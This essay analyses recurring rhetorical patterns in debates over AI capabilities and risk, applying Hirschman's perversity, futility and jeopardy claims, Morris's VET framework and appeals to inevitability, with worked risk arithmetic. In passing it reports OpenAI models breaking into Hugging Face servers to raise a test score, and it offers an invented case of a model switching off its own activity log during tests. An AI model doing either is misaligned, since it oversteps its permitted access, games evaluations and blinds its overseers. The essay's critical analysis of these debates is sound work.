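# Recurring Rhetorical Patterns in Debates over AI Capabilities and Risk

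## The AI debate and what makes an argument a distortion

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) keeps returning to what the technology can do, now or soon, and how much harm it could cause. Both questions are older than the industry. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, gave a similar warning within ten years, as ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both said their industry should slow down. Some commentators answered that the warnings were a sales pitch, a distraction from present harms, or a way to get smaller rivals banned. The essayist Scott Alexander argues against all three theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*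 (2026).

In nearly every dispute about AI, people on every side call their opponents hysterical or bought, predict that a safeguard will backfire or achieve nothing, or declare that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. These replies are sometimes right, since some critics do have a financial stake and some safeguards do backfire. They do damage when a speaker uses them without looking at the evidence, because a warning about a real defect can then go unchecked.

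A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the law identify such models by the amount of computing power they use. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. *Existential risk* usually means the risk of human extinction or something equally permanent, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that some researchers also use the phrase for threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

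### Boosters, capability skeptics and safety advocates

*Boosters* hold that AI is very capable, mostly beneficial and worth developing fast. Many run or invest in AI companies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is a typical text. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has predicted that AI and robots will make work and money irrelevant within about a decade, as the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris recounts in *VET* (2026).

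*Capability skeptics* hold that boosters greatly exaggerate what AI can do or will soon do. Many come from research on discrimination and inequality, and they still object to systems that already affect hiring, credit or policing. Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotyped group, labelled "Ethics", whose members regard much talk of AI's powers as hype and think the chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future is negligible or nil.

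*Safety advocates* hold that advanced AI could cause severe harm and needs strong safeguards. They worry mainly that a self-improving system could escape human control, or that a government or criminal group could turn AI into a weapon. Their proposals range from outside testing of new models to a worldwide halt, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends. Their estimates of the danger also vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yann LeCun, who won the award with Bengio but disagrees with him about the danger, is listed at below 0.01%.

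Who sides with whom depends on the question. Boosters and safety advocates agree that AI is becoming extremely powerful, and skeptics think both are mistaken. On regulation, skeptics and safety advocates often support the same proposals, while many boosters oppose them.

Individuals can also hold views from more than one side of the debate, most visibly the heads of the AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and a few paragraphs later that companies must improve it more slowly. He says his warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit one's own firm). Yet he dislikes doomerism himself and thinks it peaked in 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In a statement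 quoted by Lawfare, his company, Anthropic, calls its own position "peculiar" because it believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. It is betting that someone will build it regardless, and that it is better for a developer that cares about safety to do so.

Altman moved in the same direction after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls him a leading proponent of acceleration and quotes him saying that developers "may have to pace" their work so society can adapt.

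Researchers with less at stake also hold mixed views. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-workers, 59% of those who were pessimists on balance still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. So the three names work best as labels for the position someone takes in a particular argument, because they mislead when applied to people.

### Morris's VET framework

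Morris, who works at the University of Washington, published a finer-grained scheme in June 2026 to help the public "vet" what they read about AI. It sorts statements on three scales. *Valence* is how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is, including any good or bad intentions the speaker attributes to it. *Effectiveness* is how accurate and reliable the speaker thinks AI is, and how it compares with people doing the same job. *Trajectory* is how fast the speaker expects AI to progress technically, be adopted and affect society, which may happen at different speeds.

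Views on effectiveness and trajectory usually go together, so Morris combines them into one axis of a two-by-two grid. Each quadrant represents one narrative common in the American media.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
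| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" |

Amodei's essay counts as Hype because it predicts that very powerful systems will soon bring enormous benefits. Morris answers this narrative with cases in which a technology worked but people still held back from using it. Self-driving taxis have better safety records than human drivers but have spread much more slowly than their makers forecast. Vaccines alone did not end the COVID pandemic, because some people could not get them and others refused.

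Like the Hype camp, Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI will become powerful quickly, but they expect it to do harm rather than good. They use thought experiments to argue that a superintelligent system would develop its own goals and defeat any human attempt to stop it. Morris replies that such stories distort the public's sense of how likely this is, and may also lead people to trust current AI too much by presenting it as formidable.

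Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue that language models string words together by statistics and understand nothing, and they prefer terms such as "synthetic text-extruding machines". Morris points to working uses in programming, medicine and mathematics. She also sees a conflict between saying that AI does not work and saying that it will spread fast enough to hurt people. That objection is weak, because an employer can replace staff with a chatbot that does the job badly, which harms both the staff and the customers.

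Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and personal computers, which took decades to reach mass use and raise productivity. Morris thinks this underrates the speed of change. As evidence, she notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because the model could find so many serious security flaws, that AI systems have solved long-open mathematical problems, and that the leading companies now use AI to build better AI.

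The three scales are useful because they separate the questions "is it good?", "does it work?" and "how soon?", which people routinely confuse with one another. They also distinguish the Normalcy position, which would probably have counted as simply balanced under an earlier classification.

### Where the sorting takes a side

Most of the category names also imply a judgment. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a definition of hype as "misrepresentation and overinflation" of what AI can do, so anyone who files a claim under Hype is calling it false. Denial suggests that the speaker refuses to face a known truth. Doom suggests certainty, yet Morris uses it for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose stated odds of disaster have been 10%, 20% or 50%. Only Normalcy sounds neutral, and it echoes the title that Narayanan and Kapoor chose themselves. Bristow and colleagues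 find the same problem in older vocabulary. "Near term" can belittle people who work on discrimination by implying that they are short-sighted, and "safety", if it covers only extinction, implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the person it misidentifies.

A premise in Morris's treatment of Doom is a more serious problem. She writes that such narratives may lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but she gives no figure or citation, and many specialists would dispute that the probability is so low. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. Depending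 on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. According to Alexander, over half did so in a repeat survey of 1,580 researchers in 2024.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives estimates for a nearer date, 2030, from 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the risks each have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by then if developers and governments carry on as usual. With practical safeguards, the number falls to five. However, the threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower than extinction. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count, so a very large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

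These survey results do not prove Morris wrong, because surveys collect opinions about an event with no track record, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question, about three times the researchers' figure. Morris may also have only the next few years in mind, while the question to researchers set no deadline. But a one-in-twenty chance of extinction is hardly "extremely low", and the size of that chance is what safety advocates and their critics disagree about. Under Morris's classification, an estimate of 15% counts as exaggeration before anyone has examined the reasons for it. She uses cases to argue against the Normalcy camp, but she only assumes that the chance of extinction is extremely low.

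VET is therefore a fair tool for describing what someone believes about AI, but it cannot show whether the belief is exaggerated. To judge that, one has to look at how the person argues.

### Patterns, distortions and uptake

A *rhetorical pattern* is a form of argument that people reuse across topics with little change. "Follow the money" is an example. In September 2026 a wave of social media accounts claimed that a paid influence campaign was behind warnings about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used the same pattern against those accounts, arguing that industry insiders were promoting them. Johnston writes as an advocate, and he concedes that well-funded groups do push the message about AI risk and deserve some suspicion. Whether the argument is sound in either case depends on what the money paid for. The economist Albert Hirschman catalogued three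 other patterns, in which a critic says that a reform will backfire, change nothing or endanger something else of value.

Reusing an argument is not a sign of bad faith, since nobody has time to assess every claim from scratch. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that people relied on ready-made frames (habitual ways of interpreting events) to cope with the pace of news, to talk to colleagues and family, and to decide who is responsible for what.

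A rhetorical pattern produces a *distortion* when it replaces an assessment of the evidence and the speaker would use it unchanged if the facts were different. The harm matters most for *safety-relevant criticism*, meaning a specific claim that a technology may cause harm, which someone could check and act on. The *uptake* of such a criticism has three steps: people hear it, judge it on its evidence, and act on it if it is sound. Uptake does not require agreement, so it has still succeeded if a company investigates a reported flaw and shows that there is none. Distortions can disrupt any of the steps. Ridicule may keep people from hearing a criticism, an attack on the critic's motives may replace judgment of the evidence, and a claim that nothing can be done may prevent action even after everyone accepts the facts.

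### A working test

Three questions separate a distortion from a sound use of the same pattern.

1. Would the speaker say the same thing if the facts were reversed?
2. Does the claim come with a magnitude: how much, how likely, by when?
3. Does it add to the evidence or replace it?

Nobody can read a speaker's mind, so answering the reversal question usually requires a record of what the person said when circumstances were different. Alexander applies the question to the charge that AI companies warn of disaster for profit. Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the industry, so his warnings predate the commercial motive.

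Stating the size of a possible harm makes a claim easier to check. No outcome could disprove "AI could be dangerous." Amodei's September essay is more testable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may well be wrong, but in late 2027 readers will be able to compare his warning with what happened.

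All three questions apply to this invented exchange. An engineer at an AI company reports that a new model switched off its own activity log in 6 of 40 test runs, and she asks for two weeks to find out why. Her manager replies that the safety team raises an alarm before every release, and that a competitor will launch on Monday anyway.

Both of his statements may be true. But he could have said the same if the model had switched off its log in all 40 runs, or in none, so his reply fails the reversal question. He also gives no magnitudes, such as how many earlier alarms proved false or what two weeks would cost. He says nothing about the log, so the criticism has been heard but nobody has judged it.

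Now suppose he says that the team reported the same fault before each of the last four releases, that the testing software had restarted and cut off the log each time, and that the records are in a shared folder. He is still using the safety team's history against it, but his answer now includes a number and depends on facts that could have been different. The engineer can open the folder and check whether her six runs look the same.

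The engineer can fail the test as well. If she replies that he only cares about his bonus, that would be just as true if the log showed no problems. But her reply doesn't weaken her original report, and six of the 40 runs still need an explanation.

The questions are for judging arguments, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The manager's first reply would have been a distortion even if the fault had turned out to be a software restart. A missing number does not prove much in a short post or a live interview, where few people on any side give one. It counts for more in testimony, a policy paper or a decision to release a model, where people had time to find the figure.

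## Perversity, futility and jeopardy claims: Hirschman's theory and how to test them

Albert Hirschman was a German-born economist who advised Colombia's planning board in the 1950s and later studied disputes over reform in Latin America. In the 1980s, while American conservatives were attacking the welfare state, he noticed that their arguments closely resembled those earlier writers had used against the French Revolution and wider voting rights. He described the resemblance in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and in the 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*.

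Hirschman argues that opponents make these claims because the reformers' goals are popular. Few politicians want to argue against relieving poverty, so opponents endorse the goal and attack the means. Similarly, almost nobody speaks against safe AI, and much of the opposition consists of predictions about what a particular rule, warning or delay would do.

### Three predictions about a reform

A *perversity claim* is a prediction that a measure will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Edmund Burke made one in 1790, when he wrote that the French Revolution would end in "an ignoble oligarchy" instead of equality and the rights of man. The Terror and Napoleon's dictatorship made him look prophetic. A generation later the German economist Adam Müller turned the prediction into a general law that people who break their chains without religion sink into deeper slavery. In 1895 the French writer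 Gustave Le Bon warned that democracy would turn into rule by bureaucrats, because parliaments would keep passing laws to protect liberty and equality.

Critics made the same argument against the English Poor Laws, which gave public relief to the destitute. They said that relief rewarded idleness and so created more poverty. In 1834 Parliament acted on their advice and restricted relief to workhouses harsh enough to frighten people away. Riots followed, Charles Dickens attacked the system in *Oliver Twist*, and the scandal discredited the perversity claim in Britain for decades. The claim returned in the United States in the 1970s, and Charles Murray stated it bluntly in *Losing Ground* (1984): "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

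A *futility claim* predicts that a measure will change nothing that matters. The French journalist Alphonse Karr coined the slogan in 1849: *plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose* (the more it changes, the more it stays the same). In the twentieth century, critics of the welfare state argued that its real beneficiaries were administrators and social workers, so the poor would stay poor.

A *jeopardy claim* is that a measure might work but will endanger something else of value. Nineteenth-century opponents of wider suffrage said that majority rule would destroy individual liberty. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) quotes a passage in which Le Bon applies the idea to technology. He says that if democracies had been as powerful when mechanical looms and railways first appeared as they were in his own time, those inventions would have been impossible or would have led to massacres.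 US Vice President JD Vance made a milder version of the claim at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, saying that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that portrays AI regulation as a brake on innovation.

### Why neat arguments persuade

Hirschman called the perversity claim "simple, intriguing, and devastating (if true)". It also flatters the critic, who appears to foresee consequences that reformers cannot, and Hirschman suspected that some people made the claim because it felt good. He thought it was harder to persuade people of jeopardy claims because the audience has to compare a gain of one kind with a loss of another.

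Hirschman accepted that perverse effects happen but thought them much rarer than people claim. Some side effects are welcome, and some policies have hardly any. For example, nobody blinds himself to qualify for a disability benefit. Usually, side effects cancel only part of the gain and "some positive margin survives". Compulsory seatbelts may make a few drivers careless, but they are very unlikely to raise total deaths. He also argued that governments make policy in small, repeated steps and can correct their mistakes. That reasoning applies well to a testing rule that regulators revise every year. It applies less well to a worldwide halt to AI development, which nobody could try out in advance.

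Hirschman once checked a perversity claim himself. Colombia's Law 200 of 1936 was meant to turn tenant farmers into owners, but according to most local accounts, landlords had evicted the tenants instead. When he went through the historical record, he found that the law had done a fair amount of good.

The book contains little checking of this sort. A libertarian reviewer in the Mises Review complained that Hirschman classified free-market arguments instead of answering them, and the complaint is fair. Repetition is weak evidence of error, since people may have made the same argument for two centuries out of habit or because it was often right.

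The claims can also contradict each other. A rule cannot both leave a problem unchanged and make it worse, so futility and perversity claims usually come from different critics, and someone who makes both against the same AI rule has to drop one. Futility and jeopardy claims are compatible. A critic can consistently argue that a US rule will not make AI safer, because developers elsewhere will build the same model, and that American companies will lose their lead because of it, but each claim needs its own evidence.

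### The reformers' versions

While writing the book, Hirschman realised that reformers had three stock arguments of their own. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he matched each one with the claim it answers. Reformers answer the perversity claim by saying that disaster is imminent, so acting now cannot be worse than waiting. They answer futility by saying that history is on their side, and jeopardy by saying that good reforms reinforce one another, so nobody has to choose between them.

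Safety advocates rely most on claims of imminent danger, as Amodei did when he gave the internet 6 to 12 months. Boosters also warn of imminent danger, but a different one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI telling the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

The claim that history is on one's side comes mainly from AI boosters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's William Dally told US senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". From boosters, this is also a futility claim, because it implies that regulators are wasting their time.

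The claim that good things go together comes mostly from people who want more regulation, whether they fear superintelligence or biased hiring software. *The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024) calls innovation and regulation "a False Choice". Hirschman's example used almost the same words about economic growth and environmental protection. He did not tell reformers to drop this argument, but he warned that people who believe a reform has no drawbacks tend to turn against whatever later gets in its way.

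Hirschman thought the threat of disaster was the easiest of reformers' three arguments to give up, because they could argue instead that their policies were right and just. That advice suits a campaigner for higher pensions but not an AI safety advocate, whose whole case is the danger. Warnings of disaster are also sometimes right. A review in the conservative magazine Chronicles cites Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan. Safety advocates can still follow Hirschman's other advice, which was to estimate the risks of both action and inaction.

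### Sunstein's reply: measure it

Sunstein had a stake in the subject of Hirschman's book. He and the economist Richard Thaler wrote *Nudge*, which recommends interventions, such as reminders or default options, that steer people while leaving them free to choose. Critics have called nudges perverse, futile and dangerous to freedom. Sunstein concludes that evidence sometimes supports such claims, but that they are "often evidence-free speculations".

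Some nudges do no measurable good, and a few backfire. Sunstein cites the argument by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes that automatic enrolment in pension plans can reduce total saving if the default contribution is as low as 3 percent. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose six in ten workers save 8 percent of their pay, an average of 4.8 percent across the workforce. If automatic enrolment raises participation to nine in ten but lowers the average contribution among participants to 4 percent, the workforce average falls to 3.6 percent.

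Sunstein points out that critics who call a measure futile usually mean that its effect is small, which is very different. An anti-smoking measure that prevented 1,000 early deaths a year would barely reduce the roughly 480,000 that smoking causes annually in the United States, but at the $10 million he assumes for each life, it would still be worth $10 billion a year. A perversity claim also depends on how broadly one defines the goal. A calorie label that makes people thinner but less happy succeeds if the goal is to reduce obesity, but may fail if the goal is to improve their welfare.

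He adds a fourth pattern, the *argument from distraction*, which holds that a weak reform uses up the attention a strong one needs. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has this form, as does a complaint in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) about "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated account of its product and then worries about the consequences. The paper's example is emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper considers a fantasy, until campaigners redirected attention to real uses in places such as hiring. The example also counts against the distraction argument, because the exaggerated worry did not stop the campaigners from getting the better-aimed version. Sunstein thinks the evidence for distraction in general is very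 weak, since a proper test would require running history twice.

Most of the other claims can be turned into something measurable:

| Claim | What to measure | When the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Perversity | The harm the measure targets, with and without it | The harm is greater with the measure |
| Futility | The same harm | The difference is close to zero, not merely small beside the whole problem |
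| Jeopardy | The loss to the other value, set against the gain | The loss is bigger than the gain |
| Imminent danger | The chance of disaster within a stated period, with and without the measure | Waiting for better evidence costs more than acting now |
| History is on our side | Places or periods in which people resisted | Resistance made no lasting difference |
| Reforms reinforce each other | Both goals, before and after | Neither goal suffers |

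Nobody can observe a country with and without a rule at the same time, so the comparison has to come from similar places, earlier periods or an explicit estimate.

### Twelve arguments for delay

Climate policy has its own catalogue. For *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues collected arguments that accept climate change and still justify doing little about it. They began with a list from their own expertise, then refined it with written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from four countries. They ended up with twelve arguments in four groups:

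- **Someone else should act.** Individuals should change their habits, other countries emit more, or others will take advantage of whoever goes first.
- **Small changes will do.** New technology will solve the problem, fossil fuel companies are part of the solution, existing targets are impressive enough, or policy should offer incentives and no restrictions.
- **Action costs too much.** It hurts the poor, threatens living standards, or will lose public support unless it is perfect.
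- **It is too late.** Society cannot change that much, or catastrophe is already certain.

The last two groups are jeopardy and futility claims under other names. The second group does not fit Hirschman's scheme, because its users offer a weaker remedy instead of predicting that a strong one will fail. In AI policy, voluntary safety commitments can serve as the weaker remedy when companies present them as a reason not to pass a law.

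Lamb and colleagues say that these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. In their view, the arguments become delay when they misrepresent the facts, stir up hostility or make action look impossible. The paper does not measure how often people use each argument or what effect it has, so it works as a list of things to check. An advocate who uses it to dismiss every worry about the poor as "delay" is doing what Hirschman's critics accused him of.

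Advocates can also cause delay. Stern's (2020) reply, *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, lists three of their habits that do so, including insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. A possible example in AI policy is *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which argues that national safety rules are insufficient because companies can move their work to laxer countries, and that governing AI will take more coordination than successful arms control did. That may be correct, but a legislator could easily take it as a reason to do nothing until the whole world agrees.

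### When a rule pushes risk elsewhere

The worry about laxer countries is a *displacement* argument, and arithmetic can show when it succeeds. Suppose an activity has 100 units, each carrying a risk of 1. A new rule cuts the risk of each unit that stays by 30 percent, but 10 units move to places where each carries a risk of 2.

The 90 units that stay now carry 90 × 0.7 = 63 units of risk, and the 10 that move carry 10 × 2 = 20. The rule still lowers total risk from 100 to 83, though displacement cancels 13 of the 30 units it could have removed.

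To find the point at which it backfires, let *r* be the cut in risk per unit, *m* the share of activity that moves, and *k* the riskiness of the new location compared with the old one before the rule. The remaining risk, as a share of the original, is

(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) + *mk*

and it exceeds 1 only when *m* is larger than *r* / (*k* − 1 + *r*). With the figures above, that is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23 percent. So the perversity claim holds if more than about 23 percent of the activity moves, and the futility claim holds if the share is very close to that.

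The answer is sensitive to *k*. If the new location is no riskier than the old one was, the rule can never backfire. If it is five times as risky, the rule backfires once about 7 percent of the activity moves. Anyone who says that a safety rule will drive development abroad is therefore estimating both how much will move and how much more dangerous it will be there, but usually states neither estimate.

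### Huang: apocalypse warnings will backfire

In May 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) described an interview with Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help but that their predictions will backfire. He said it would be "hurtful" if they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needed more engineers than ever. He supported guard rails on AI but called it "ridiculous" to frighten people into thinking that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs.

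Huang was answering several warnings at once, and the type of claim he makes depends on the warning. His argument is a perversity claim when applied to forecasts of job losses, because a warning meant to protect young workers would instead keep them out of good careers. It is a jeopardy claim when applied to warnings of extinction, because a shortage of programmers would be a real harm but would not make extinction more likely. Huang would still have to weigh that harm against any reduction in risk that the warnings achieved.

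The jobs version holds only if students avoid software because of the warnings, rather than because of layoffs or wage changes, and employers later cannot find enough engineers. The resulting loss must also exceed any good the warnings do, such as prompting governments to pay for retraining.

Huang estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, and Ma adds that the hiring site Indeed has seen rising demand for software engineers. Those figures are evidence about demand today, but they do not show that warnings have changed anyone's choice of degree. Nor do they show what demand will be in 2030, when a student who starts a four-year course in 2026 will look for work. A better test of the warnings' effect would compare enrolment in computing with enrolment in subjects that the warnings seldom mention. An estimate of AI's net effect on jobs would also need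 the number of jobs lost.

The main weakness in Huang's argument is that, by his own wording, the warnings hurt graduates only "if it turns out" that the country needs more engineers. If AI does eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, the graduates who listened will be glad they did. The claim that the warnings backfire therefore adds little to the older disagreement over whether the job forecast is right. His hiring data is some evidence against the forecast, but a rise in demand up to 2026 cannot settle what happens afterward.

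### Slowing the US hands the lead to China

Abiri's article divides the case for sacrificing regulation into three premises, all of which must be true. A burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, safety rules must slow development enough to matter, and the security that comes from leading must outweigh the dangers of rapid, lightly governed development.

Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity.

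Later estimates are mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

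Percentages on different rankings do not form a trend, so time is a better measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI finds that since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The American lead is short, but it has lasted, and Abiri gives too little weight to its persistence.

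When the gap is given in months, anyone can calculate how long a slowdown would have to be to erase it. If Chinese developers keep their pace, a one-month delay for testing cuts a seven-month American lead to six months, and a six-month pause cuts it to one. A one-year pause would put China five months ahead. If Chinese developers slowed by half as much as the Americans, the six-month pause would leave a four-month lead.

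Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if American ones stopped, because following is easier than leading. A laboratory that distils American models would have less to copy. Smaller budgets would also hold some of them back. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu, combined. Those are only two firms, and a long enough halt would let richer ones catch up. On this evidence, the claim is wrong about a few weeks of testing but plausible about a year-long halt that only the United States observes.

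Abiri's second premise concerns ordinary rules such as licensing and disclosure. He cites research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is a reasonable reply to Vance, but it doesn't help someone who proposes a deliberate slowdown, because that proposal is meant to reduce speed.

His third premise again depends on *k*, the relative riskiness of the place to which development moves. Much of the disagreement over China is about the value of *k*. Someone who mainly fears that the Chinese government will use AI for war and surveillance will set it high. Someone who mainly fears a system that no developer can control may see little difference between laboratories in California and Beijing. On that view, the rule cannot backfire by displacing development.

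The speed at which AI spreads also weakens the case for Abiri's own side. If rivals soon match any American model, an American rule cannot keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page describes how GLM 5.3, an open model, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. On this evidence, a critic could call a purely American safeguard futile. But Sunstein's distinction between a modest benefit and none applies here, because software companies would have six months to repair flaws before every criminal has the tool.

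In places Abiri falls into the patterns Hirschman warned reformers about. He says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", that racing "guarantees" the release of AI beyond human control, and that the opposing view survives because it serves powerful interests. He quantifies none of these claims. His figures on the American lead support his argument much better than this language does.

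### Warnings speed up the race

Anyone who says that AI could overpower humanity is also saying that AI could be extremely powerful. Some critics conclude that such warnings attract investors, companies and governments, and so bring the danger closer.

Hirschman made a similar claim about earlier warnings. He suggested that writers who predicted the failure of mass democracy may have helped to destroy it in Italy and Germany between the wars by weakening people's faith in it. "To the extent the claim is justified", he wrote, their predictions would be history's most striking example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. With AI, the cause would have to be too much faith in the technology.

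Anthropic offers some support for the claim that warnings about AI speed up its development, since the company gives the danger of AI as part of its reason for building it. Warnings that persuade people of the danger can evidently add a competitor. To show that they speed up the whole field, one would also need to know whether the same people and money would have gone into AI anyway.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records two opposing predictions on the related question of how information about rival AI projects affects risk. One is that such information raises the risk. The other is that developers who learn of a rival's difficulties or halts may stop too, or proceed more carefully. These could both be true, depending on the news. Developers would have a reason to hurry if they heard that a competitor will have superintelligence by 2028, and a reason to check their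 own models if they heard that a competitor's model had escaped from its test. Altman's remark about pacing, made after the Hugging Face break-in, fits the second prediction, although it doesn't show that development slowed.

With a small change, the displacement calculation also covers this case. Suppose warnings lead developers to take precautions that cut the risk per unit of development by 30 percent, but also increase the amount of development. The warnings increase total risk only if development grows by more than about 43 percent, because 0.7 × 1.43 is roughly 1. If the precautions cut the risk per unit by only 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 11 percent. A race can itself weaken the precautions this much if companies in a hurry skip the tests that the warnings persuaded them to adopt.

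Researchers could look for both effects at once by comparing investment, new entrants and safety spending before and after prominent warnings. They would need to separate warnings that stress how soon powerful AI will arrive from warnings that describe a specific failure, because a perversity claim about warnings in general could be right about the first kind and wrong about the second.

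## Appeals to inevitability

An *appeal to inevitability* holds that a development will happen whatever anyone does, so resisting it is pointless. It is broader than a futility claim, which concerns a single measure. Boosters use it against regulators, as Nvidia's William Dally did when he told senators that the genie was out of the bottle. Anthropic relies on a version of it to explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. Safety advocates have used it against one another. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists the reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI, including that everybody would probably just die a few years later anyway.

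### Four claims in one word

"AI is inevitable" can mean any of these:

1. The capability is physically possible.
2. Someone will build it.
3. It will arrive by a given date.
4. No policy can change when it arrives, who builds it or how safe it is.

A system that is certain to arrive by 2030 must be possible, but a system can be possible without being certain to arrive. Cloning a person is very probably possible, since biologists have cloned sheep, dogs and monkeys, but there is no credible report of anyone doing it.

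People can be slow to develop even a technology they badly need. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. As Grace recounts, bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

The claim about policy needs its own evidence, because people can be sure that something is coming and still expect to influence how it comes. For example, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, think that nobody can prevent superintelligence but that governments could delay it to 2040.

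There is now strong evidence that very powerful AI systems are possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of software task its models can complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. It says that AI able to design its own successor "is not inevitable", and that what happens next depends on whether the trend continues and what people choose to do if it does. The trend also depends on people's choices, because companies produced it by choosing to spend heavily. Extrapolating it assumes that they will keep making that choice.

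Sunstein's point that a small benefit is different from no benefit also applies to delays. Grace suspects that many people who worry about AI treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

### How the belief can bring about the outcome

The older argument for inevitability is about technology in general. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces its modern form to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge said he was more certain that machines would transform human life than he was about the technical route they would take. Ten years later he gave three reasons: progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, and nobody will pass up the advantage of being first.

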